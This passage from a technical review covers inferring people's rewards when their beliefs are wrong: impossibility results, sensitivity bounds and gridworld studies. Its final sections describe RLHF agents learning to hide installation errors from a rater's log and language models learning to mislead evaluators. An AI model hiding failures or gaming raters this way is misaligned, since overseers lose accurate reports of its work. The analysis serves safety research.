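### Why the rewards have to be known

Estimating a person's beliefs and rewards together, without any practice tasks, would be more convenient. Reddy and colleagues say that their method can do this in principle, but that the beliefs are then usually too hard to learn in practice.

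The two-button machine shows why. Suppose the learner doesn't know what the woman wants, and considers it equally likely that she understands the buttons or has them backwards. If she presses the right button, she may want X and have the buttons backwards, or she may want Y and understand them. Both explanations fit equally well, so the learner's probability that she wants X stays at 0.5, even if she presses the right button a hundred times.

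The learner could instead assume that most people understand the controls. If it starts out 90 percent sure of this, one press lowers its belief that she wants X to 32 percent, and further presses lower it toward 10 percent. The learner is wrong about what the woman wants, and no amount of data will correct it. In the long run, its confidence that she wants Y equals its initial confidence that people understand the controls.

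Armstrong and Mindermann prove a much more general result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is the person's reward function and p is a planner that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's reasoning, biases and false beliefs. Even a learner that knows exactly what the person would do in every state can't tell which pair produced that behavior.

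The proof is that for any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces that policy. So every reward function fits everything the person does. This ambiguity remains when nobody knows how rational the person is, even though watching an optimal person in enough different environments can resolve other ambiguities about rewards.

A natural reply is that such planners are silly, and that a sensible learner would prefer simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann tested this idea with a standard measure of simplicity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. They found three absurd explanations that are nearly as simple as any explanation of the person's behavior can be:

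- The person wants nothing and follows a fixed routine.
- The person values doing exactly what they do, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The person hates doing exactly what they do, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

They also show that if (p, R) explains the behavior, so does a pair in which the person has the opposite values and the planner pursues the opposite of what it is given. The second pair needs only two extra minus signs, so it is about as simple as the first, and preferring simpler explanations doesn't help the learner tell a person's true values from their reverse.

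These results depend on using a reasonable programming language, since a contrived one could make any explanation short. The further claim that the true explanation is more complicated than the absurd ones is a conjecture, supported by informal arguments such as one based on how much people disagree about which decisions are irrational.

The theorem allows for any planner at all, but the same problem arises when a learner allows only for false beliefs about the dynamics. Take any reward function that depends only on where a person ends up and doesn't rate all places equally. Suppose the person believes that, in every state, the action they take leads to the best place and all the others lead to the worst. Whatever they do is then optimal according to their beliefs. A learner that allows for any belief can therefore fit any such reward function to anyone's behavior, including the reverse of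 the true one.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a learner needs what they call normative assumptions to make progress. These are assumptions about the reward function or the planner that no observation could establish. People must share some of them, since they often agree about what others want and what mistakes others make. The researchers in the lunar lander study made such an assumption when they treated the rewards as known. They assumed that someone asked to land between the flags wanted to do that and not, for example, to crash.

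### Joint estimation when beliefs are correct

In their 2016 test of their method for estimating rewards and dynamics together, Herman and colleagues made the person's beliefs identical to the real dynamics.

In these experiments, a simulated traveler crosses a landscape taken from a satellite image. A step in the chosen direction succeeds 80 percent of the time on open ground but only 30 percent of the time in forest, so the traveler must choose between a short route through the trees and a longer, more reliable one. If the traveler avoids the forest, the learner has too little data to estimate directly how often steps there succeed. But because the traveler knows the success rate, the detour is evidence that the forest is hard to cross. Because the joint method uses this evidence, it needed far fewer demonstrations than two methods that don't.

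This works because there is only one set of dynamics to find, and the traveler's successes and failures are direct evidence of it. When the traveler's beliefs can be false, the learner has to infer both the beliefs and the rewards from the choice of route.

Reddy and colleagues tested a variant of this method on their scrambled grid. The learner estimated the person's rewards and possibly false beliefs together. It did better than chance but much worse than the method that had learned the beliefs from tasks with known rewards. They attribute the weaker result to the difficulty that Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

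### Learning how people plan

False beliefs about the dynamics are only one way planning can go wrong. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn a person's whole way of planning from data, including any faults in it. Their opening example is a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and still finishes late. The student may have underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier, but the dates alone would also fit a student who overestimated it and wanted to finish even later.

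They trained a neural network to imitate how a simulated person turns rewards into actions, then used it to work backward from the person's behavior to the rewards that would explain it. They tried two ways around the impossibility result. The first method is given the rewards for 7,000 of the 8,000 tasks. The second is given none, but assumes that the person plans fairly well. It starts with a network trained to imitate optimal planning, then adjusts the network and the rewards together. Both methods also assume that a person plans in the same way on similar tasks.

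The simulated people moved around grids of 14 by 14 squares, where a step sometimes slipped sideways. Some gave too much weight to the present or looked only a few steps ahead. The overconfident ones overestimated the probability of a step's most likely result, and the underconfident ones underestimated it, so both had false beliefs about the dynamics. Each type also had a noisy version, which chose actions by the Boltzmann formula.

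The table gives the percentage of the maximum reward that a robot would earn by planning with the inferred reward function. All four methods used the same kind of network. The first two trained it to imitate optimal or Boltzmann planning and then left it unchanged.

| Simulated person | Assumes optimal planning | Assumes Boltzmann planning | Learns from known rewards | Learns by assuming near-optimal planning |
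|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 87.5 | 70.7 | 82.1 | 86.7 |
| Underconfident | 88.0 | 74.7 | 86.7 | 88.5 |
| Overconfident, noisy | 7.0 | 84.1 | 79.2 | 86.3 |
| Underconfident, noisy | 86.7 | 91.3 | 91.2 | 92.4 |
| Average of all 12 types | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 |

On average, the two learning methods did better than either fixed assumption. But for the people with false beliefs, learning from known rewards never beat the better of the two assumptions. That method's high average comes largely from noisy people who gave too much weight to the present. Still, with this method nobody has to guess which assumption will suit a given person.

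Shah and colleagues found that the network was a bigger problem. When the person planned optimally, an exact planning program recovered 98 percent of the reward, compared with 86 to 89 percent for the learned networks. They conclude that the loss from using a network outweighs what a learner gains by adapting to a person's biases. However, that comparison favors the exact program, because its assumptions were right for this person. Its average over all 12 types of person was 72 percent, because it did very badly with some of the noisy ones.

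The exact program also recovered 97.5 percent of the reward from overconfident people and 98.9 percent from underconfident ones, although it assumed their beliefs were correct. In the scrambled grid, the same assumption made the inference fail. An overconfident person still thinks a step north will probably take them north, so they head for the places they like, even if they take more risks on the way. Someone with scrambled buttons may head in the opposite direction. The harm from a false belief therefore depends on what it makes a person do, and the mathematical bounds on small errors in a person's world model concern how large that harm can be.

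Another version of the second method illustrates the impossibility result. When Shah and colleagues left out the initial training on optimal behavior, the learner had no information about rewards and no built-in assumption that people plan well, and it recovered only 2.6 percent of the maximum reward. Yet on new grids with the walls in different places, it correctly predicted 73 percent of an overconfident person's actions, compared with 64 percent for the version that had the initial training and recovered 87 percent of the reward. This fits a warning Steinhardt and Evans had given two years earlier, that a model with the wrong values might predict behavior better than one with the right values.

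### Work since 2025

In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) also use known rewards, but they don't model how people plan or what they believe. They train a network on many examples of behavior paired with the reward functions behind it, so that it learns to infer the reward function directly from behavior. They prove that, with enough data and a flexible enough network, its inferences approach the best possible from the behavior. On Shah and colleagues' grids, it did at least as well with every type of simulated person as the earlier method that learned from known rewards, and it recovered nearly all of the reward.

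They also tested it on a simulated robot arm. In some tests the arm always reached for a point away from the real goal, much as someone with a consistent false belief would. The network could handle this because the error was systematic. If everyone mixes up two buttons, a press is still good evidence of what the person wants, but if only half of people do, it is no evidence, and the network can't infer the person's goal from it.

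The central assumption is that people behave the same way during training and afterwards. If the network learned from people who had the buttons the wrong way round, it would infer the wrong reward from someone who understood them. The network also needs a lot of data. The main experiments used 1,280 tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 situations labeled with their true reward. In a simple reaching task, cutting this to 80 tasks with 100 labels each lowered the score from 0.93 to 0.50, where 1 means reaching the goal. The labels came from a simulator, and Schwarzer and colleagues describe getting them from people as an important open problem.

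Other recent work takes the beliefs as given or estimates them first. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) assumes that the learner already has a function describing what a person believes after each observation. These beliefs matter when people rate AI behavior they can only partly see. *MA-UITD* (2026) infers the separate rewards of several interacting agents. It first estimates the agents' beliefs from their behavior, then holds those beliefs fixed while inferring the rewards, so an error in the first step would carry over into the second. The paper leaves inferring both together to future work.

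The economic models that Rawat and Rust survey assume that people choose rationally. This assumption rules out the absurd planners in Armstrong and Mindermann's proof, but it doesn't rule out the woman at the two-button machine, who chooses rationally given what she believes the buttons do. To find out which place she wants, a learner still needs independent evidence of those beliefs.

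## How far a small error about a person's world model can distort the inferred values

A learner's estimate of a person's beliefs will usually be slightly wrong, so it matters how much a slight error can distort the values it infers. Suppose the woman at the two-button machine knows that the right button leads to X and the left button to Y, but thinks that each button fails 10 percent of the time and takes her to the other place. In fact the buttons never fail, and the learner assumes she knows this. X is worth 1 to her, Y is worth 0, and β = 1.

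She values pressing the right button at 0.9 and the left one at 0.1, so she presses the right one 69 percent of the time. The learner assumes she believes the buttons always work, so it infers that X is worth 0.8 to her instead of 1. If she had thought the buttons failed only 1 percent of the time, it would have inferred 0.98. In this case, a small error about her beliefs distorts the inferred values only slightly.

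*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that, under certain conditions, the error in the inferred values stays in proportion to the error in the model of the person. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that no error about the dynamics, however small, is guaranteed to be harmless. The two results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions and measure the distortion differently.

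### A tiny error that ruins the inference

Hong and colleagues study a learner that picks the single reward function that fits the data best, instead of keeping a probability for each candidate. A set of numbers θ, such as the feature weights, describes each reward function. They measure the error in the learner's behavior model by its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the person's real behavior:

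D = Σ p(a) · log( p(a) / q(a) ), where the sum runs over every action a.

Here p(a) is the probability that the person takes action a, and q(a) is the probability that the learner's model assigns to that action for someone with the same reward function. D is zero if p and q are equal for every action, and large if the person often takes actions to which the model assigns almost no probability.

Their first theorem covers any problem with continuous actions, such as how far to push a joystick, and any set of demonstrations. In every such case, there could be a person whose behavior is as close as one likes to the learner's model, in every state and for every reward function, but whose values the learner infers with a squared error in θ of more than half the largest possible.

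The paper includes an example much like this one. A person can set a dial anywhere from 0 to 1, and θ, also between 0 and 1, describes whether they like low or high settings. The learner sees one setting, 0.99, and infers that θ is close to 1. But people whose θ is close to 0 choose as the learner expects, except that they are a billion times as likely as it expects to choose a setting in an interval around 0.99 that is only a trillionth wide. Anyone who knew this would conclude that θ is close to 0.

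The habit affects only about one in 1,700 of these people's settings, and D is about 0.01. Hong and colleagues consider such cases unlikely in practice because the habit has to match the demonstrations the learner happens to see. In the example, the same person would almost always choose some other setting, where the habit would make no difference.

### When the error stays in proportion

The second theorem is more hopeful but requires a condition called strong log-concavity. If one plots the logarithm of an action's probability against θ, the curve must bend downward everywhere by at least some amount c. Roughly, this means that an action that becomes less attractive as θ rises can't become more attractive again as θ rises further. Under this condition,

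expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) · D,

where D is now the average divergence over the states the person visits.

The published proof contains a mistake. In its last step, it averages over the choices that someone with the inferred reward function would make, when it should use the choices the real person made. But if the learner has unlimited data, a shorter argument gives the same bound:

1. The learner picks the θ whose predictions diverge least from the person's behavior.
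2. The divergence at the true θ is D, and at the learner's θ it is somewhere between 0 and D. The two therefore differ by at most D.
3. Because of the log-concavity condition, moving away from the learner's θ increases the divergence by at least c/2 times the squared distance.
4. So c/2 times the squared distance to the true θ can't be more than D.

This argument needs the condition only for the learner's model, whereas Hong and colleagues assume it for the person's real behavior as well.

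In the two-button example, the unknown θ is the value of X. The woman presses the right button 69 percent of the time, and a learner with the true value of X but a wrong model of her beliefs would predict 73 percent. This gives a D of 0.0042. If the value of X lies between 0 and 1, c is 0.197, so the squared error can't exceed 0.042. The actual squared error is 0.04, just below that bound.

The bound gets worse when people choose more reliably. If X might be worth up to 5, c falls to 0.0066 and 2/c rises from about 10 to about 300. Someone who likes X that much almost always presses the right button, so their choices provide little information about whether X is worth 4 or 5 to them.

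Strong log-concavity can also fail in ordinary situations. In a nine-square grid that Hong and colleagues describe, the value of going up from the center is the larger of θ and 10 − θ. Going up is best when θ is at most 4 or at least 6, but not in between. Similar failures can happen whenever an action leads to a further choice, because the action's value then depends on the best of the options that follow.

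Skalse and Abate call the condition opaque and point out that Hong and colleagues don't establish whether it normally holds. Hong and colleagues acknowledge the danger. Someone who relied on the bound when the condition failed could get a catastrophically wrong reward function without knowing it.

### A bound of 100

To apply the theorem to false beliefs, Hong and colleagues need to know how much a false belief can change behavior. They prove that

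D ≤ 2 · |A| · R_max · Δ / (1 − γ)²,

where |A| is the number of actions, R_max is the largest possible reward in absolute terms, and γ is the discount factor. Δ is the largest difference between the believed and assumed dynamics for any action in any state. To calculate it, one adds up the differences in the probabilities of all the next states. If the person thinks an action succeeds 75 percent of the time and the learner assumes 70 percent, Δ is 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.1.

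With five actions, an R_max of 1, a γ of 0.9 and a Δ of 0.1, the bound is 100. With these settings, the values of two actions in the same state can differ by at most 20, so the Boltzmann formula gives even the worst action a small probability. D therefore can't exceed about 21, whatever the person believes, and a bound of 100 provides no information. The bound starts to be useful only when Δ is below about 0.02, which means the person's beliefs are within about one percentage point of what the learner assumes.

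The formula can be tightened, because the proof adds up the errors in the values of all the actions where the largest error would be enough. Using only the largest error removes |A| from the formula and lowers the bound from 100 to 20. For small errors, Hoeffding's lemma gives a still tighter bound, D ≤ ½ · (R_max · Δ / (1 − γ)²)². If Δ is 0.001, this bound is 0.005, while the published one is 1.

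These improvements don't remove the factor 1/(1 − γ)², which becomes very large when the person cares about the distant future. Some of this growth is reasonable, since a small mistake about each step can add up over a long plan. But it means the theorem's guarantees are weakest for long tasks.

### Tests in simulations and with people

Hong and colleagues also measured the errors directly. They used three gridworlds of 8 by 4 squares, each with a goal worth 3, some lava, and a waypoint worth 1 where the person could stop instead of continuing to the goal. Each move had a 30 percent chance of going in an unintended direction. The learner was given everything except the value of the goal, which it inferred from 64 possible values between 1 and 4.

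The simulated person underestimated the chance of slipping, a kind of overconfidence psychologists call an illusion of control. Such a person heads past the lava toward the goal even when the waypoint is close and safe, so a learner that assumes the person knows the risks may overestimate how much they want the goal.

The error in the inferred value was small when the person's behavior diverged only slightly from the learner's model. The same false belief distorted the inferred value by different amounts in different grids, and the distortion was largest in the grid where the belief changed the person's behavior most. The divergence in behavior was therefore a better guide to the error in the inferred value than the size of the false belief.

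Hong and colleagues conclude that these results agree with their theorems, but the theorems hardly constrain them. For a person who ignores slipping altogether, Δ is 0.6, and with five actions and a γ of 0.98 the bound on D is 45,000. The squared error in the goal's value can't exceed 4 anyway, because the true value is 3 and the learner considers nothing below 1. The paper doesn't report c for any experiment, so it's unclear how close the errors came to the first bound. The experiments are better seen as independent evidence that moderate errors about a person's world model often cause moderate errors in the inferred values.

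The next test used a version of Lunar Lander with continuous controls, and the learner had to infer the landing pad's location. One simulated pilot misjudged how strongly the engine pushed the craft sideways, so it failed to reach the pad. Other simulated pilots were still learning to fly. In both cases, the error in the inferred location again increased with the divergence.

Finally, Hong and colleagues collected flights from 10 people and trained a program to imitate them. Like the players in Reddy and colleagues' study, these people failed to allow properly for gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers gave the learner increasingly accurate models of human behavior by mixing the imitation with a near-optimal pilot in different proportions. The more of the imitation they mixed in, the more accurate the inferred location became, and none of the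 small errors remaining in the models led to a terrible result.

Part of this result was inevitable, because mixing in more of the imitation always reduces the divergence. The experiment tested only whether the error in the location would fall with it. The series of models also moved directly toward the correct one, whereas a researcher improving a model of human behavior doesn't know what the correct model is and might fix one mistake while introducing another.

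Each of these learners had to estimate only one number. An error can show up in many more ways when a model has many unknown weights.

### Assuming the wrong bias

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, looked at larger errors. They simulated people with eight kinds of bias or noise and compared learners that knew about the bias with learners that assumed Boltzmann choice and correct beliefs. Two of the biases are false beliefs about the dynamics:

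- Someone with an illusion of control raises each probability to the power n and rescales the results to add up to 1. With n = 2, an 80 percent chance of success feels like 94 percent.
- An optimist gives more weight to good outcomes, multiplying each probability by exp(ω times the value of the outcome) before rescaling. A negative ω describes a pessimist.

The main measure was how much probability the learner gave to the true reward function. In 20 small random environments with 64 candidate reward functions, the learner that wrongly assumed Boltzmann choice did very badly, and could do worse than one that ignored the person's behavior and kept its prior. The same thing happened with the original two-button machine.

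Chan and colleagues found that knowing the type of bias often helped a great deal, even if the learner had the wrong value for n or ω. This supports Hong and colleagues' view that better models are worth having even if they are imperfect. But it didn't help in every case, so the result doesn't show that every approximate model is safe.

They also found that a biased person can reveal more about their values than a rational one, provided the learner knows the bias exactly. In one gridworld, a rational person moves away from a dangerous hole no matter which of two rewards is larger. An optimist risks the hole to reach the larger reward, so the learner can infer which one they prefer. In the random environments, the most informative people were optimists with an ω of 3.16, who multiply the odds of an outcome by about 24 for each extra point of value. So the harm in the earlier comparison came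 from the mismatch between the person and the learner's model, not from the false beliefs alone.

These results seem much worse than those of Shah and colleagues, whose exact planning program did well with overconfident people despite assuming that these people's beliefs were correct. But the two studies used different tasks and measured different things. A learner can assign almost no probability to the true reward function and still choose a similar one that leads to nearly the same behavior.

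### Why no error is guaranteed to be harmless

Skalse and Abate ask for a guarantee that covers every reward function a person might have. They assume the learner has unlimited data, so it can determine exactly how often the person takes each action in each state. It then finds a reward function that would produce this behavior according to its model of the person. The model is robust to a particular error, with tolerance ε, if the inferred reward function is always within distance ε of the true one.

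The full definition adds three conditions. The learner must also stay within ε when its model is correct, it must never see behavior that its model rules out, and its model must differ from the person's real behavior.

The distance they use depends on how two reward functions rank policies:

- 0 means that they rank all policies in the same order.
- 1 means that they rank all policies in the opposite order.
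- Around 0.5 means that they are more or less unrelated, which is true of most pairs.

To calculate it, they remove the differences that don't affect the ranking, rescale both reward functions to the same size, and take half the distance that remains. If the result is small, acting on one reward function instead of the other can't lose much reward compared with the gap between the best and worst policies. If it is large, there are cases where it would lose a lot. In the earlier paper *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) considered only whether the two reward functions had exactly the same ranking or the same optimal policies, which didn't distinguish small errors from large ones.

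The theorem about false dynamics applies to any behavior model in which people care only about an action's expected reward, not about how that reward is spread over the possible next states. This includes optimal choice, Boltzmann choice and the soft version that Reddy and colleagues used. No such model is robust for any ε below 0.5 if the believed and assumed dynamics differ at all.

A gambler can accept or decline a bet on a fair coin. Heads is worth +100 to them and tails −100, so the bet is worth 0 on average, the same as declining. But the gambler believes the odds are 51 to 49 in favor of heads, so they value the bet at 0.51 × 100 − 0.49 × 100 = 2 and accept it 88 percent of the time. The learner assumes the gambler knows the coin is fair, so it can explain their choices only by concluding that the bet has an average value of 2 at fair odds.

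Now suppose that two other gamblers, Ann and Ben, have the same false belief but value the outcomes differently.

| | Value of heads | Value of tails | Value of the bet at 51 to 49 | Real value at fair odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | +51 | −49 | 2 | 1 |
| Ben | +149 | −151 | 2 | −1 |

Ann and Ben also accept 88 percent of the time, but the bet is good for Ann and bad for Ben. If accepting or declining is the only decision, their reward functions rank the policies in opposite orders and are a distance of 1 apart. Any reward function the learner infers from their identical behavior must be at least 0.5 away from either Ann's or Ben's, which is where the 0.5 in the theorem comes from.

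The same thing happens with a smaller false belief. If the gamblers think the odds are 50.1 to 49.9, it happens when Ann's values are +501 and −499 and Ben's are +1,499 and −1,501. The theorem doesn't limit the size of the rewards, so a pair like this exists however small the false belief is.

The false belief can also be about a single action in a single state. Skalse and Abate explain that the person could then behave the same way under a reward function that depends mainly on taking that action as often as possible and under one that depends mainly on taking it as rarely as possible.

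They also give an example with a larger error. A person walking on a grid believes the floor is slippery, so that a step to the right is equally likely to take them right, up and to the right, or down and to the right. In fact, every step goes where they intend. One reward function might give 1 point for each of these three moves, while another might give −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1 point on a slippery floor, and one can choose the rewards for the other directions in the same way. The learner then can't tell which reward function the person has, even though on the real floor the first rewards moving right and the second penalizes it.

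The theorem is partly about ambiguity that would remain even if the learner had the correct model of the person's beliefs. A learner given the fact that Ann and Ben believed the odds were 51 to 49 still couldn't tell them apart, because they behave the same way. It would at least allow for the possibility that the bet is bad for them, whereas a learner that assumes they know the odds would infer with certainty that the bet is good.

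### How both results can be true

In the bet, a tiny error about the odds changes Ben's behavior a lot. He accepts 88 percent of the time, but would accept only 27 percent of the time if he knew the odds. The divergence is 0.83, about 200 times that of the woman who thought her buttons failed 10 percent of the time, even though his error is a tenth the size of hers. His error has a larger effect because the rewards are larger. A one-percentage-point error in the odds matters much more when an outcome is worth 150 than when it is worth 1.

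Hong and colleagues' formula accounts for the size of the rewards through R_max. If no outcome is worth more than 100 or less than −100, an error of one percentage point in a probability can change the value of a single bet by at most 2. As beliefs become more accurate, this limit falls to zero. Skalse and Abate don't limit the size of the rewards, so a smaller error can always have just as large an effect if the rewards are large enough.

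However, limiting the rewards wouldn't be enough to give Skalse and Abate's guarantee, because they measure distance differently. Suppose we divide all of Ann's and Ben's values by 151, so that no outcome is worth more than 1. The bet is then worth about 0.007 to Ann and −0.007 to Ben, though both think it is worth 0.013. Mistaking one person for the other would lose very little value in absolute terms. But their rankings are still opposite, so the distance between them is still 1 by Skalse and Abate's measure.

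The two measures can disagree in either direction. At the two-button machine, the learner gave X a value of 0.8 instead of 1. Hong and colleagues would count this as an error, but Skalse and Abate would not, since X is still better than Y. In the other direction, Skalse and Abate prove that models such as Boltzmann choice aren't robust to arbitrarily small changes in the observed behavior. Someone who values a bet at 0.01 accepts it 50.25 percent of the time, and someone who values it at −0.01 accepts it 49.75 percent of the time. These two people have similar values and behave almost identically, but they rank accepting and declining the bet in opposite orders.

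Which measure is better depends on how someone will use the result. If the learner only has to decide whether Ann should take a bet worth 0.007, a mistake hardly matters. But reward functions are often useful for guiding a robot in new situations, where the same error may matter more. Hong and colleagues say they measure the distance between the values of θ because they can't bound how badly a robot would perform in an unknown environment, since there could always be one that magnifies a small disagreement.

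The results also differ in how they treat ambiguity. Hong and colleagues assume that only one value of θ fits the data best. They do this to keep ambiguity separate from misspecification, but the assumption also excludes cases like Ann and Ben. Strong log-concavity excludes them too. If two values of θ led to identical behavior, strong log-concavity would make every action more likely at the value halfway between them, which is impossible because the probabilities must add up to 1. Skalse and Abate object that in most real problems many reward functions fit equally well.

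The theorem about false dynamics is a worst-case result, so a single pair like Ann and Ben is enough to make a model fail, even if the learner would do well with almost everyone else. Hong and colleagues instead average over the demonstrations and the states the person visits. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that a weaker guarantee may be more relevant when we know something about which reward functions are likely. For example, if 95 percent of people have reward functions in some limited set, the learner always picks one from that set, and the model is robust within it, then the inferred reward function will be close to the true one at least 95 percent of the time.

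Restricting the learner to a limited set of reward functions is a reasonable way to avoid bizarre ones, but the set has to contain the person's real reward function. If it doesn't, the restriction protects the learner from errors about beliefs but gives it the wrong feature class.

Some of the bad cases are also realistic. Rare disasters combine very large rewards with small errors about probabilities, as the coin bet does. Suppose a cyclist would lose 100,000 points from a serious head injury and 0.5 points from the nuisance of wearing a helmet. On each trip, the helmet has a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing such an injury, so its protection is worth 1 point. The cyclist thinks the chance is 1 in a million, which is too low by only nine in a million. They therefore value the protection at only 0.1 points and leave the helmet at home. A learner that assumes the cyclist knows the risk and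 always does what is best will conclude either that they would lose less than 50,000 points from a head injury or that they dislike helmets more than they do.

### Rewards that depend only on states and actions

In Skalse and Abate's theorem, the reward for an action can depend on the next state. Many researchers use reward functions that depend only on the current state and the action, but converting to this form does not avoid the problem. In their longer paper, Skalse and Abate explain that the rewards for the next states can always be replaced with their average, but the result is equivalent only for one set of dynamics. The average of +100 and −100 is 0 at fair odds and 2 at the gambler's odds, so the person and the learner would disagree about the new reward function.

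If a person cares only about the act of betting, not what follows, their beliefs about the coin don't affect their choice. Ann and Ben can't differ as they did before, and the theorem's argument no longer works.

But the problem returns if the reward comes one step later. Suppose heads takes the gambler to a room where they can only collect a prize, and tails takes them to a room where they can only pay a penalty. The rewards now depend only on the state and the action, but the value of the bet still depends on the odds. With the values in the table, Ann and Ben still behave identically (ignoring any discount for the delay). Restricting rewards to states and actions therefore rules out one form of the ambiguity but doesn't make small errors harmless in general.

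More varied choices would help the learner tell Ann's rewards from Ben's. Suppose it could offer each of them a choice between going to the heads room and going to the tails room with a bonus of 200 points. For Ann, the tails room plus the bonus is worth 151 and the heads room 51, so she would take the tails room. For Ben, the tails room plus the bonus is worth 49 and the heads room 149, so he would take the heads room. Because this choice involves no coin, their beliefs about the coin would not affect it. It would therefore reveal their rewards, unlike Reddy and colleagues' practice tasks, which revealed people's beliefs.

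Skalse and Abate recommend caution with inferred rewards and call for algorithms that tolerate misspecification. They cite a 2021 algorithm by Luca Viano and colleagues, designed to reduce the effects of wrong dynamics. It addresses a mismatch between the expert's environment and the learner's, as when someone demonstrates a task on a dry floor and a robot has to do it on a wet one.

If an expert correctly plans for a dry floor but the learner assumes they planned for a wet one, the learner makes the same mathematical error as if it had overlooked a false belief. In both cases, the person planned with different probabilities from the ones the learner assumes. In practice, though, the learner can find out from the expert's movements how the dry floor behaves, and so which probabilities the expert used. It can't infer a person's probabilities this way if they are wrong about their own environment.

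## Raters who judge AI behavior from incomplete observations

AI developers often learn what people want by asking them to rate model outputs. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a rater sees two outputs and picks the one they prefer. The developer fits a reward function to many such choices, usually with the Boltzmann formula for two options, and then trains the AI to produce outputs that this function scores highly.

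The rater's options are largely known, since both outputs are on the screen, but the rater may be wrong about what the AI did to produce them. In 2017, OpenAI researchers used human ratings to train a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. The raters watched videos and sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because they thought the hand was holding it. The learner then counted their approval as evidence that they wanted the hand there.

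### How the AI looks to the rater

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, built a mathematical model of such raters. The AI follows a trajectory ξ with return G(ξ), which is the total reward along the way. The rater sees only a display o, such as a video or a log, and forms a belief B(ξ | o), which gives a probability for each trajectory that might lie behind it. To the rater, the display is worth

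V(o) = Σ B(ξ | o) · G(ξ), where the sum runs over every possible trajectory ξ.

The rater then uses these values to choose between two displays according to the Boltzmann formula. In Jeon and colleagues' framework of reward-rational choice, B is the grounding function because it maps each display to the trajectories the rater has in mind.

Standard RLHF assumes that the rater saw everything, so it treats each of the rater's choices as a judgment of what the AI actually did. If a given trajectory always produces the same display o, then with unlimited comparisons the learner values every trajectory at V(o), up to a constant. An AI trained on these values looks for trajectories that appear good to the rater.

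The main example in the paper is an AI agent that installs software while a rater reads the log. The agent first installs a graphics driver, which earns 1 point. It can then try to install a program called CUDA, which earns 10 more points if it succeeds and loses 5 if it fails. The agent can also run this installation with error messages switched off, in which case a failure loses 6. If the log shows only the driver, the rater can't tell whether the agent stopped there or hid a failure.

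Suppose half of all attempts succeed, and the rater thinks such a log has a 50 percent chance of hiding a failure. Stopping after the driver is worth 1 and a hidden failure is worth −5, so the rater values the log at −2. An agent that hides its errors gets 11 when it succeeds and appears to get −2 when it fails, so its average appears to be 4.5. Its true average is 3, because each failure is actually worth −5.

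The table also includes a harder installation, where only 10 percent of attempts succeed and the rater is 90 percent sure that a log mentioning only the driver hides a failure.

| Policy after installing the driver | Easier: real value | Easier: apparent value | Harder: real value | Harder: apparent value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Try, and log any errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
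| Try, and hide any errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the easier case, the agent should attempt the task and log any errors, but RLHF trains it to hide them. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. In the harder case, the agent should stop, but RLHF trains it to make an attempt that will probably fail, because the rater finds silence suspicious and prefers a visible failure. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, since the agent gives up value to show the rater what it is doing.

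The exact definitions compare the AI's policy with a reference policy, which here is the best policy. E⁺ is the average amount by which the rater overestimates the return, and E⁻ is the average amount by which they underestimate it.

- Deceptive inflation means that E⁺ and the apparent value are both higher than under the reference policy.
- Overjustification means that E⁻ and the real value are both lower than under the reference policy.

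E⁺ rises from 0 to 1.5 in the easier case, and E⁻ falls from 5.4 to 0 in the harder one. "Deceptive" refers to the effect on the rater's beliefs, so an AI can meet the definition without intending to mislead anyone.

Lang and colleagues prove that if RLHF prefers a worse policy to the best one, the worse policy must show at least one of these failures. The proof rests on a simple identity:

apparent value = real value + E⁺ − E⁻.

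The worse policy has a higher apparent value and a lower real value than the best one, so its E⁺ − E⁻ must be larger. Either E⁺ is higher, which is deceptive inflation, or E⁻ is lower, which is overjustification. The theorem sorts the possible failures into these two kinds, but it doesn't show how often they happen or how much harm they do.

More suspicious raters would help only in some cases. In the easier case, RLHF picks the right policy once the rater's suspicion exceeds 83 percent. In the harder case, no fixed level of suspicion works. The agent learns to hide its errors if suspicion is below 83 percent and to try openly if it is above.

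The model keeps B the same throughout training. A rater who knew exactly how the agent behaved and reasoned perfectly about the real dynamics would value its policy correctly on average. For example, if they knew that it always tried and always hid its errors, they would treat silence about CUDA as a sure sign of failure and correctly value the policy at 3. Lang and colleagues consider such knowledge unrealistic, but real raters may well become more suspicious after catching an agent hiding something.

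### Evidence from human evaluators

The raters in these experiments were simulated. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) instead tested whether people with limited time or expertise become worse at judging a language model's answers after the model has gone through RLHF.

After RLHF with a task-specific reward function, the evaluators' error rate on question answering rose from 42.9 to 58.5 percent, which is worse than random guessing. With a general reward function, it rose from 40.8 to 48.2 percent. RLHF made people approve of the answers more often, but didn't necessarily make the answers more correct. The evaluators accepted many more wrong answers than before, and in question answering they were often completely confident about them.

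A model trained on a reward closer to the real goal misled people far less often when it was wrong. This suggests flaws in the usual training reward, rather than RLHF itself, were a major cause of the problem. The models are from 2024, so the figures may not apply to current models.

The experiment fits the theory only loosely. Lang and colleagues' rater lacks information because the log omits it, whereas a person can see an entire answer and still not know whether it is correct. For example, *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that someone has to check an answer's citations to tell whether it is well sourced or only looks that way, and that rating procedures skip this laborious step.

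### Recovering values from known beliefs

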